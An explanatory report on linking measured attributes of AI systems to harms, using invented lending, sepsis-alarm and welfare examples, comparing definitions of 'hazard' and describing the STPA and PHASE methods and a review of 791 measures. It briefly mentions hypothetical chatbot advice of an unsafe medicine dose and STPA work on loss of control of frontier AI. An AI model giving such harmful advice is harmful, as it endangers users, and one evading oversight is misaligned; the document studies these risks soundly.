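# Linking Hazards to Harms in AI Evaluation

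## How a measured attribute is connected to a harm

Responsible AI is the field concerned with the social and ethical effects of AI systems. Much of its practical work is evaluation, in which a developer, auditor or researcher measures a property of a system to judge whether the system treats people acceptably. The property may be how a lending system's approvals are distributed across groups, or the share of a chatbot's answers that contain offensive text. According to *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), researchers began to widen AI evaluation from performance to such questions in the early 2010s, and lawmakers and standards bodies have since drawn on this research, including the drafters of the European Union's AI Act.

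People usually take these measurements because they worry about harm. But the measurements describe a system, and several steps lie between the system and harm to a person, any of which can fail while the others hold. Rismani and colleagues, who reviewed 791 published measures, describe these steps in terms from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how technical, human and organisational parts work together.

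### From a component to a harm

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on personal loans. The system approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another.

A *component* is a measurable part of an AI system. Rismani and colleagues distinguish five, listed here with the lender's version in parentheses: the data or input (the applicants' files), the model (the scoring model), the output (the approvals and refusals), the interaction between user and output (how loan officers handle the scores), and the full system (the whole arrangement, including the complaints desk). The figures 60 and 42 are measurements of the output.

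An *attribute* is an observable property of a component or of the system. Here, the attribute is the distribution of approvals across the two groups. An evaluator who records only approvals does not measure the output's other attributes, such as the distribution of mistaken refusals.

A *measure* is a procedure for assigning a value to an attribute. For approvals a common choice is disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the advantaged group's:

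(42 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = 0.70

An evaluator could just as well subtract one rate from the other and report a gap of 18 percentage points. The two methods can give different results for how serious a disparity is. With approval rates of 10% and 7%, the ratio is again 0.70, but the gap is only 3 points.

A *criterion* is the standard or threshold someone uses to judge whether a measured value is acceptable. Until someone chooses a criterion, the lender's ratio of 0.70 is only a description. Strict parity requires a ratio of 1.00, and a widely used rule of thumb requires at least 0.80, so the lender fails both.

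A *hazard* is a condition in which one or more attributes lie outside acceptable bounds, so that harm can follow. The lender's hazard is that one group systematically receives fewer approvals. "Systematically" makes this a claim about how the system behaves, including towards people who have not yet applied, while the ratio summarises only 200 past decisions.

The *hazardous state* is the state of the system while a hazard is present, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. Rismani and colleagues write that violating a criterion "can signal a hazardous state". The signal is not always reliable, because a badly set threshold can lead to a false alarm or a missed hazard.

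Rismani and colleagues define *harm* as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world", a definition they take from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022). In the lending case, the system turns down a woman who would have repaid, and she borrows elsewhere at a higher interest rate. If the first lender would have charged 8% and the second charges 14%, she pays 600 more in interest on a one-year loan of 10,000.

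The forward reading now runs from the approvals to the woman's extra 600, but the ratio does not establish that such a woman exists. The system turns away creditworthy people only if some of the applicants it rejects would have repaid, and the ratio does not measure that. Three invented cases show how poorly the ratio can indicate whether creditworthy people are being turned away.

| Case | Approved, first and second group | Would repay, first and second group | Ratio | Creditworthy applicants refused |
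|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal creditworthiness | 60 and 42 | 60 and 60 | 0.70 | 18 |
| Unequal creditworthiness | 60 and 42 | 60 and 42 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Equal approvals, badly chosen | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | 1.00 | 18 |

In the cases with a ratio of 0.70, every approved applicant would repay. In the case with equal approvals, 18 of the second group's approvals go to people who will default, and 18 people who would have repaid are refused loans. A lender with a perfect ratio can therefore do as much of this harm as a lender with a ratio of 0.70, and another lender with a ratio of 0.70 may do none of it. Unequal creditworthiness may itself result from past injustice in wages or lending. That harm would have a different origin, and changing the approval rule might or might not repair it.

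### From the harm back to its origins

An analysis can also start from the harm, here the woman whom the lender turned down, and look for its cause. The disparity between groups is one possible cause, but there are others in every component.

A loan applicant's file may contain an unpaid debt that belongs to somebody else. If she is in the second group and the lender corrects the record, approvals in that group rise from 42 to 43, and the ratio of the second group's approvals to the first's rises from 0.70 to 0.72, a change nobody would notice. If she is in the first group, the correction raises that group's approvals from 60 to 61 and the ratio falls to 0.69, so the measure gets worse even though the lender has removed a harm.

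The fault may also lie in the model. Perhaps its designers trained it on salaried borrowers, and it scores freelance income as unreliable. If freelancers are equally common in both groups and equally likely to repay, the system can reject creditworthy freelancers at the same rate in each, and comparing the groups will not reveal the pattern.

Another possible hazard is that an error in the record produces a wrong score, and a loan officer with the authority to overrule it never questions scores. The ratio doesn't reveal this, because an evaluator computes it from final decisions, which look the same whether officers studied each file or accepted the scores without checking. Observing this hazard requires a measure of how users interact with the output. Rismani and colleagues list one, the acceptance rate, which records how often people follow a system's suggestions. A high rate still needs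 interpretation, since officers who agree with a good system will also have one.

Finally, the lender may have given her no way to contest the decision. Shelby and colleagues note that profiling does more harm when people have little ability to contest or remedy an algorithm's decisions. A missing appeal procedure is a property of the full system, so inspecting the model or its outputs would not reveal it.

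A harm can result from several hazards, either as alternatives or in combination. In this case, the harm would have been avoided if the officer had caught the wrong record or if the record had been correct. Components that each work as their designers intended can still injure someone in combination, so system safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from that field, provides a systematic way to search backward from a harm to its hazards.

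A hazard can also exist without harm. The lender may have found the ratio of 0.70 while running the system on old applications before launch, when no applicant's loan depended on the result. After launch, officers may reverse the mistaken refusals, or every refused applicant may find an equally cheap loan from another lender. In each case the attribute is out of bounds, but nobody is worse off. The lender could not count on this continuing, because it does not control what other lenders offer. Because a hazard can exist without harming anyone, an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a system is free of hazards.

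### Five types of harm

The refused loan is one of many kinds of harm. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms these sources describe into five types.

*Allocative harms* occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups, for example by wrongly denying mortgages to people of colour. *Representational harms* occur when a system reinforces the subordination of social groups. Shelby and colleagues give the example of an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women. *Quality-of-service harms* occur when a system works worse for some people because of who they are. One study of speech recognition found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

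The other two types extend beyond the individual user's interaction with the system. *Interpersonal harms* are adverse changes in relations between people or communities. In one case, after a woman left a controlling partner, her car's air conditioning kept switching off, and customer support told her that a second person was using the car's app. *Social system harms* are large-scale effects on society, such as the depletion of water and energy by the data centres that train and run models.

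The types of harm overlap, and Shelby and colleagues advise against treating them as mutually exclusive. The woman in the lending example suffers what they call opportunity loss when the lender turns her down and economic loss when she pays more elsewhere, both of which they class as allocative harms. If the refusals repeat a stereotype about her group, she may also suffer a representational harm. The type of harm affects what evidence is needed. A loan contract records the extra interest, but someone has to ask her whether she felt demeaned. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the literature they reviewed is largely academic and Eurocentric and leaves out the work of community advocates, so their taxonomy, which covers harms researchers had written about by 2022, may miss others.

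### Four meanings of "hazard"

The term "hazard" predates AI evaluation, and organisations that now publish on AI use it to mean different things. Rismani and colleagues took their definition from system safety. The main authority in that field is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote the standard guide to the STPA method with John Thomas: Leveson and Thomas (2018), *STPA Handbook*. In his teaching slides on the method, Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Losses can include death, injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure. Analysts who follow this definition do not need to estimate how likely the worst-case conditions are before they call a state hazardous.

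Many product-safety definitions derive from Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote for committees that draft safety provisions. Its first edition defined a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the online electrotechnical vocabulary, reproduces the same definition of hazard from the 1999 edition and adds examples: electric shock, crushing, cutting, toxic, fire and drowning hazards. A live wire behind a panel is a hazard in this sense, but it causes harm only if somebody comes into contact with it. A woman who is refused a loan would not count as harmed under the first edition's definition, since she is uninjured and her property is undamaged.

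The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) needed definitions of AI hazards and incidents for reporting. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Hazards include near misses. An AI incident is an event of the same kind that does lead to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months to arrive at this wording.

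This scheme sorts events by their outcome, whereas system safety describes a condition that persists whether outcomes are good or bad. It also recognizes harm before a system is deployed. Shelby and colleagues describe harm as a result of deployment and operation, while Perset and Aranda accept that development alone can do harm, for instance when a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. They also count a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a harm, so a regulator might record the lender's pattern of refusals as an incident before anyone has shown that any refused applicant paid more.

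AILuminate is a chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association for AI benchmarking. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, it primarily measures a system's propensity to respond hazardously to malicious or vulnerable users. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, list twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and specialised advice. They define hazards as potential sources of harm and credit the OECD, although the phrase is closer to Guide 51 than to the OECD's "AI hazard". In practice, the categories sort the content of responses. Evaluators mark whether each response violates a category's rules, and Ghosh and colleagues state that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

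One chatbot answer shows how much the choice matters. A user asks how much of a common painkiller to take in a day. The chatbot recommends a dose well above the safe maximum and adds that the user should check with a pharmacist.

An analyst in Leveson's tradition would treat the single answer as evidence of a hazard, namely that the system gives out unsafe doses. The worst-case environment might be a user in pain with a full packet, late at night when no pharmacy is open. The advice to check may make the loss less likely, but it doesn't remove the hazard.

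Under Guide 51, the obvious source of harm is the medicine, which the guide's vocabulary calls a toxic hazard. Sources disagree on whether the chatbot's answer is also a hazard. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, defines hazard the same way, and its examples include hazards due to incorrect information. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, an article from the consultancy Johner Institute, argues that incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly and belongs in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. On that reading, the medicine is still the hazard and the chatbot's answer is a cause.

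The OECD's definitions classify the event by whether harm results. If the pharmacist corrects the figure, the event is a near miss and therefore an AI hazard. If the user takes the dose and falls ill, the answer becomes part of an AI incident, or of a serious AI incident if the user dies.

AILuminate's annotators would find the answer acceptable because it includes a disclaimer with its advice. For medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, Ghosh and colleagues instruct them to check only whether a response gives advice and whether it has a disclaimer, not whether it is accurate. They would fail a response that gave the same user the correct dose without a disclaimer.

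| Framework | What a hazard is | Wrong dose with disclaimer, nobody acts on it | Wrong dose with disclaimer, user falls ill | Right dose, no disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | A state of the system | Hazard | Hazard and loss | No hazard from the dose |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | A potential source of harm | The medicine is a hazard, the answer arguably so | Hazard and harm | The medicine is still a hazard |
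| OECD | An event that could plausibly lead to harm | AI hazard | AI incident | Neither |
| AILuminate | A category of response content | Non-violating | Non-violating | Violating |

The AILuminate rule is defensible on practical grounds, because evaluators can check thousands of responses for a disclaimer far more consistently than they can judge medical accuracy. But a good grade for specialised advice is then evidence about disclaimers rather than the accuracy of the advice. As in the lending example, the evaluators have measured an attribute of the output against a criterion, and several more steps separate that attribute from a person's illness. Two organisations that each report "hazards found" may be counting different things, such as states, sources, events or sentences, in which case their totals are not comparable.

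### Whether the number captures the concept

The steps so far have assumed that the measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. The degree to which it does is called *construct validity*, and a measure can fail on this ground before anyone asks about harm. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea from the social sciences to algorithmic fairness in "Measurement and Fairness" (2021). As Rismani and colleagues summarise it, they showed that common fairness measures often conflate a theoretical concept with its operationalisation, the concrete procedure used to measure it. Anyone who calls 0.70 "the fairness of the lending system" makes this mistake.

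*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) adapts a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that distinguishes four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term such as "demeaning text". The systematised concept is a specific formulation of it, for example a list of linguistic patterns that equate a social group with an animal, an object or a disease. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the data, here a classifier trained to find those patterns. The measurements are the classifier's labels for individual outputs.

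Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, whose makers gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The workers had to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, understandings, so it is hard to tell what the scores measure.

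For the lender, the background concept is fair lending, and people disagree about what that means. It can be systematised as a requirement that both groups have the same chance of approval, or that applicants who would repay have the same chance in both groups. In the case of unequal creditworthiness above, an evaluator who considers all applicants gets 0.70, and one who considers only those who would repay gets 1.00. In the case where approvals were equal but badly chosen, the results are reversed. Both evaluators could calculate correctly and still report opposite findings about fairness. Separating the levels lets the lender's customers and a regulator debate which requirement they want, while statisticians check whether the instrument works.

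Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for whether an instrument works. Content validity concerns whether the instrument captures all relevant aspects of the systematised concept, and convergent validity concerns whether its results resemble those of already validated instruments. *Predictive validity*, the degree to which a measure's values predict a later outcome of interest, bears most directly on harm. In the three invented cases, the ratio among applicants who would repay shows which lenders refuse creditworthy people, while the ratio among all applicants does not. The better predictor is harder to compute because a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved. Someone has to follow the refused applicants to learn whether they would have repaid and what they paid elsewhere.

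## Tracing a harm backwards with hazard analysis

In the lending example, a single refused loan had possible causes in every component of the system. Engineers call the organised search for such causes hazard analysis, and try to do it before anyone is harmed. They can use several methods, which are based on different ideas of what an accident is.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst goes through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. *Fault tree analysis* starts with an accident, such as an exploding tank, and works back to the events that could produce it, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where one is enough. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces this kind of analysis to the 1940s and names military technology and the Apollo mission among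 its early uses.

Both methods can be used to estimate how often an accident will happen. If an accident requires two valves to stick, and each sticks once in 1,000 uses, the accident should happen once in a million uses, provided the valves fail independently. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft on which a similar assumption was wrong. The manufacturer of its lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The valves that should have opened to clear the smoke had no power, because the battery malfunction had also shut down the unit that supplied them.

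Leveson and Thomas accept that studying parts separately worked well enough for older electromechanical equipment, but argue that it works less well for systems with a lot of software, where an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander had to run its descent engines until touchdown and then stop them at once. Sensors in its legs signalled touchdown to the software, but they also gave false signals while the legs were unfolding. Engineers knew that such sensors did this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

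No part of the lander was broken, so an analyst looking for broken parts would have found nothing. Leveson therefore calls safety an *emergent property*, one that arises from how parts interact. For example, every airline could fly well-maintained aircraft with competent crews, and there would still be chaos if they all tried to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. Safety depends on a controller who keeps the aircraft apart.

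In the early 2000s Leveson developed this idea into a general account of accidents, the *Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (STAMP). According to STAMP, accidents happen when the people, software and organisations that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) argued that models built on failure events account poorly for software errors, complex human decisions and organisational causes. The argument is stronger for AI systems because an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

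The older methods are still useful. In slides from 2018, INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, assigns FMEA to failures that endanger nobody, such as a part that wears out early and only costs money to replace. It assigns STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to dangers that involve no failure. For failures that are also dangerous, the slides list both fault trees and STPA. An analyst can include a design mistake in a fault tree, but only once someone suspects the mistake. The disagreement is over which method would have led an analyst to ask about the lander's leg sensors.

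### The four steps of STPA

STPA has four steps, and analysts repeat them as the design of a system changes. The lander illustrates each one.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses, the system boundary and the hazards. A loss is the violation of something a stakeholder values, such as life, privacy or reputation. The *system boundary* encloses the parts over which designers, operators or automated controllers have some control. In an example from Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, a company repairing a roof can put up fences on that roof but not on the house next door. Hazards are states inside the boundary that could lead to a loss. For the lander, the loss is a failed mission, and one hazard is that the engines are off while the spacecraft is still in the air.

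The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A *controller* is a person, organisation or piece of software that makes decisions about something else, the *controlled process*. It acts on the process through *control actions*, drawn as downward arrows, and receives information about the results through *feedback*, drawn as upward arrows. Controllers with more authority are placed higher in the diagram. Each controller has a *control algorithm*, its way of deciding what to do, and a *process model*, its representation of the state of the process. For a human controller, the process model is a mental model. On the lander, the flight computer controls the engines, and its process model includes whether the spacecraft has landed.

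In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. There are four ways for this to happen:

- the controller does not provide an action that the situation requires;
- it provides an action that is wrong or dangerous in that situation;
- it provides a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order;
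- it continues an action for too long or stops it too soon.

A complete description names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the lander's error as the computer giving the command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air.

Finally, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, the circumstances that could cause each unsafe control action. Thomas traces the lander's command to its process model, which wrongly recorded the spacecraft as on the ground. Vibration as the legs unfolded had sent the computer a touchdown signal while the spacecraft was still in the air. The analyst can then write requirements that would prevent the scenario, for instance that the software must ignore touchdown signals until the legs have locked.

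Analysts can also turn a hazard into a constraint by stating the condition the system must never enter. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), one of several recent applications of STPA to the most capable AI models, derives constraints from eight hazards. One constraint requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. Such a constraint gives evaluators a criterion, but they still need ways to measure capability and the strength of the safeguards.

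### Adapting the method to AI

Most published guidance on STPA concerns systems such as aircraft and nuclear power plants, where people broadly agree on what counts as an accident. In a study first posted in 2024 and since revised, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tested how well the steps carry over to AI by following Leveson and Thomas's handbook on three real applications. The study produced a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

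| Case | Technique | How the researchers gathered information | Boundaries they analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for preterm infants, Netherlands | Linear regression | A published article on the project and conversations with its developers | Data collection, model development, clinical use |
| Automated insulin dosing, Canada | Reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices through rewards | Regular meetings with two reinforcement-learning researchers over several months | Dosing by the device, design of the algorithm, patient care |
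| Storyboarding for video | Text-to-image generation | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants | Data processing, integration into a product, use by an artist |

The cases differ in how much a human decides. A clinician makes the final decision about an infant with suspected sepsis, an artificial pancreas delivers insulin without human approval, and a filmmaker uses generated images as raw material. The researchers drew nine control diagrams, one for each boundary. The lead author did the analyses, which took 10 to 12 hours per boundary in the storyboarding case, and then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Co-authors reviewed the results, and students in a graduate course tried an early version of the guideline.

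PHASE changes STPA most in its first step. To the traditional losses of life, property and environment, it adds performance-related losses, such as wasted time and damage to a physician's reputation, and sociotechnical losses, such as those of privacy, creativity and diversity. Analysts using PHASE look for sociotechnical losses with the help of taxonomies such as Shelby and colleagues' five types of harm. PHASE also draws the boundaries of the analysis around the work of developing and using a system instead of around the model. Developers choose the data and the design, but those the researchers consulted said they had little control over what a model learns from them.

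In PHASE, an AI system's position in the control diagram can change with how it is used. If physicians may ignore the sepsis alarm, the alarm is feedback to them and sits below them in the diagram. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm constrains their decisions and the system becomes a controller, whatever its developers call it. Two hospitals can therefore face different hazards from identical software.

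The search for unsafe control actions needed little change, but the researchers found that social context often mattered more than timing. They sorted the actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and breakdowns in coordination between teams. In the fourth step, they added scenarios in which a system's capabilities change through updates, retraining or wider use and the safeguards don't keep up.

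### From an injured infant to a clinical variable

The sepsis case is an example of a backward search. Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that appears after the first week of life. Its early symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and a blood culture gives useful results only once the disease is well advanced. The Dutch system estimates an infant's risk before a clinician suspects sepsis. At the time of the study it ran in shadow mode, making predictions for research while clinicians treated infants without using the predictions. The following chain therefore describes a possible injury, and its numbers are invented.

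The chain starts with an infant who suffers lasting damage because treatment came too late. A hospital can record deaths and disabilities, but sepsis also harms infants in wards without AI. To learn whether the system contributed, the hospital would have to compare similar infants treated with and without it.

The hazard is one step back from the harm, and the researchers describe it as the physician diagnosing sepsis too late. The hospital could measure the hours between the first signs of infection and the start of treatment. Reviewers would later reconstruct those first signs from the records. The criterion could be a maximum number of hours.

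The delay could result from an unsafe control action by the physician, who does not order a blood culture even though the alarm has correctly signalled a high risk. The corresponding measure is the share of correct alarms that physicians follow with a culture within a set time. An accuracy test of the model would not capture this because it depends on how physicians respond to the alarm. The hospital should also count unnecessary cultures, since a physician who promptly orders a culture after every alarm would score perfectly on this measure.

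The physician may have held back because they misread the alarm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 infants have sepsis, and that the system flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 healthy infants. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. A physician who treats an alarm as a near-certain diagnosis will give antibiotics to many healthy infants, and one who has seen dozens of false alarms may stop reacting. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon list this alarm fatigue among their loss scenarios. The hospital could ask physicians what proportion of flagged infants they believe to be infected. A physician who answers 80% or 1%, when the true figure is about 16%, has a faulty process model.

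Missing feedback could explain why the misunderstanding lasts. If nobody tells physicians how earlier alarms turned out, they cannot correct their estimates. In another of the study's scenarios, developers make decisions about the model without timely advice from clinicians and produce a system that clinicians cannot interpret. Feedback is a property of the full system, and some aspects of it are simple to measure. The hospital could check whether physicians have a way to report a missed case, what share of missed cases reaches the developers, and how many days this takes.

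The fault may lie further back, in the training data. One hazard in the study is that the data contain clinical variables that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. For example, one of these variables might record whether someone has ordered a blood culture. It would predict sepsis very well in old records, because physicians order cultures for infants who look ill, but it would be useless in a system meant to warn physicians before they suspect anything.

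Suppose the system flags 90 of 100 infected infants in the test data, but 70 of these flags depend on the order for a culture. The developers would correctly report that the system detects 90% of cases, but it would give early warning for only 20 infants. The developers could find the problem by comparing when each variable entered the record with when a physician first suspected sepsis. They could also retrain the model without the culture order and see how far its performance falls.

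The badly chosen variable harms an infant only if the model stays silent until someone suspects sepsis and the physician takes that silence as reassurance. A physician who ignored the silence and examined every infant as before would still notice the illness. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon call such harms combinatorial. One advantage they see in the control diagram is that a single scenario can involve several links at once. A conventional accuracy or fairness audit of the model could report acceptable results while the hazard remained.

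### Who draws the control structure

The diagram shapes the rest of the analysis, so it matters who draws it. STPA teams usually consult insiders such as engineers, managers and operators. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) also invited outsiders who deal with a system's effects. They studied an unnamed Dutch municipality where caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people have translated from the law, and it does not learn from data.

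The municipality describes Avola in its algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. De Troya and colleagues drew a first map from the register and other documents, then held two three-hour workshops. Six of the study's eight participants took part in the mapping: two municipal staff, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Each spent 40 minutes alone annotating a large printout of the map before discussing it with others. The researchers then combined the six annotated maps into one.

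Municipal staff added the political hierarchy, from the aldermen who commissioned Avola up to the national parliament. The civil society participants added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked whether the municipality had repeated its risk assessments for the current version of the software, and to whom its developer was accountable.

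The ombudsman's staff added the least to the diagram, mainly organisations and counsellors that help citizens. One of them said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. Another called the approach "a completely different way of thinking" from an ombudsman's work, which concerns how a decision affects a person. Adding more boxes would not resolve their objection, because someone could complete the diagram and still learn little from it about what losing a benefit does to a family.

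De Troya and colleagues used the combined map for a full STPA. In one scenario, a citizen's record is out of date, a possibility an ombudsman participant had raised. Avola recommends refusing the benefit, and the caseworker approves the recommendation because the program supposedly just applies the law. The citizen complains, but staff handle each complaint separately, so nobody notices that the same error recurs. If the citizen turns to the ombudsman, the available documents mention "legal tests" of the software without describing them, so the ombudsman cannot judge whether Avola applies the law correctly.

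These scenarios involve the input, the caseworker's use of the output and the arrangements for complaints. The researchers say the register alone would not have revealed them. The study aimed to include many perspectives, but no welfare applicants, caseworkers or developers took part. Participants worked only on the control structure, while the researchers wrote the losses and scenarios.

### How reliable the results are

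The choice of losses and boundaries can determine what an analysis finds. In the insulin case, one reason for developing the algorithm was that clinical trials often exclude people from minority populations and people with several illnesses, so standard doses suit them less well. When Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew the boundary around the device, they identified 17 unsafe control actions, none of which directly concerned a social or ethical risk. After drawing it around the algorithm's design, they found that a narrow training environment could leave out underrepresented patients and produce ineffective doses for them. An analyst who examined only the device could have reported a thorough search and still missed a problem the algorithm was meant to address.

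The list of losses can differ even within one project. The main text of the PHASE study gives four losses for the sepsis case, while the supplement gives five, adding loss of quality. The supplement discusses unfair treatment of patient subgroups under "quality", so a reader looking for allocative or quality-of-service harms might not think to look there.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that analysts' values affect the result and that the method is flexible enough for a careless analyst to leave out social factors. They reply that an explicit list of losses lets others see and challenge omissions. This is an advantage over an informal discussion, provided that the list reaches people who would notice what is missing. They also recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds analyze the same system and compare their lists, and they call for industry standards on what a good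 analysis should contain.

Even a careful team will not find every hazard. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon say their own loss scenarios are not exhaustive. Thomas has tried to reduce the problem by giving the fourth step a more formal structure. His aims in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) include helping beginners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to check scenarios for completeness. Reviewers can use such a check to find an arrow in the diagram that the analyst skipped, but not to find a person missing from the diagram. The sepsis researchers left nurses and parents out of their clinical diagram for simplicity, although a nurse who silences an alarm could matter as much as a physician who misreads one. The framework also describes relationships as control and feedback, which fits poorly when colleagues reach a decision together.

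Comparing the hazards found by different teams would give a rough estimate of how many they all miss. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, a second team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all hazards, the total is about 30, and the two teams together have missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training will tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. The welfare study comes close to this comparison because people in different roles contributed clearly different parts of the map, but it did not count the hazards each participant would have found alone.

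Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every evaluation against traditional techniques, it found all the causes the others found and many more. In some cases, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the analysts could not work backwards from a known answer. For evidence, however, the handbook refers readers to talks at STPA workshops. The PHASE researchers, who went on to build on STPA, also compared it with FMEA on text-to-image models. They judged STPA to be more structured and better at capturing hazards from a company's way of working.

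The evidence on cost is similar. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, claims that the systems approach is orders of magnitude less expensive. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that a small team can find serious problems, but Google made the judgement in hindsight, and the pilot does not show how many of the same defects another method would have found. The cost also depends on the analysts' skill. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, advises that analysts need training and practice with a qualified instructor, as they do for most techniques.

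STPA also does not show how often unsafe control actions happen. The sepsis analysis produced 33 of them across its three boundaries, and a hospital with the money to address five would want to know which are most frequent. A loss scenario establishes only that a sequence of events is possible given how the system works, and a scenario that happens once in ten years can look as convincing on paper as one that happens every night.

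Leveson and Thomas leave probabilities out because calculating the probability of a failure requires events that follow a statistical pattern, as the wear of metal parts does. They argue that software and people do not meet this condition. The lander's software, for example, would have shut down the engines on any descent that produced the same signals, rather than failing at some random rate. An analyst who made up a probability for such an error might use it to dismiss a hazard that was certain to cause an accident.

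The argument is less persuasive once a system can be observed in operation. A hospital can count how many alarms its physicians ignored last month without a theory of how a physician's mind works. Machine-learning models are probabilistic, as the PHASE guideline notes, and developers can run them thousands of times and count the errors. STPA can identify where an error would be dangerous, and so which errors to count, but someone still has to collect the data. In the welfare case, the municipality had not done so. It stated in its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights that errors occurred but were too marginal to express as a number, so de Troya and colleagues could describe how a citizen might wrongly lose a benefit but not how often this happened.

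## What a review of 791 published measures found

An analyst who has identified a hazard needs a way to observe it. Computing researchers have published hundreds of measures that might help, usually as tests of whether a system respects an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 of them and asked which component each one concerns, what it measures there, and which hazard and harm its values could indicate.

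### How the team found and coded the measures

The team carried out a scoping review, which maps the existing work in a field instead of pooling results to answer one question. They took their principles from Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena's 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines, which lists eleven: fairness, transparency, trust, privacy, non-maleficence, beneficence, responsibility, freedom and autonomy, sustainability, solidarity, and dignity.

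A companion article, *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025), describes the search in more detail. The team searched the publications of the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE, two large professional bodies in computing and engineering. Early searches returned up to 8,000 results for a popular principle such as fairness, many of them irrelevant. After trying 108 queries, the team kept 22 that searched for terms close together in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. These queries returned 1,677 papers, and the team added 310 from reference lists and 40 from experts.

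After removing duplicates, reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of 1,618 papers. Two reviewers had to vote for a paper before it went forward, and the lead author settled disagreements. The reviewers read 593 papers in full and kept 257. They rejected papers that named a measure without fully describing it, had not gone through peer review, or dealt with embodied systems such as autonomous vehicles. The 257 papers contained 791 measures, an average of about three each.

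Demographic parity, which compares approval rates as in the lending example, shows how the team coded a measure. Its criterion is equal rates across groups, its attribute is the distribution of the system's output, and its hazard is a disparate distribution. The primary harm could be allocative and the secondary harm representational.

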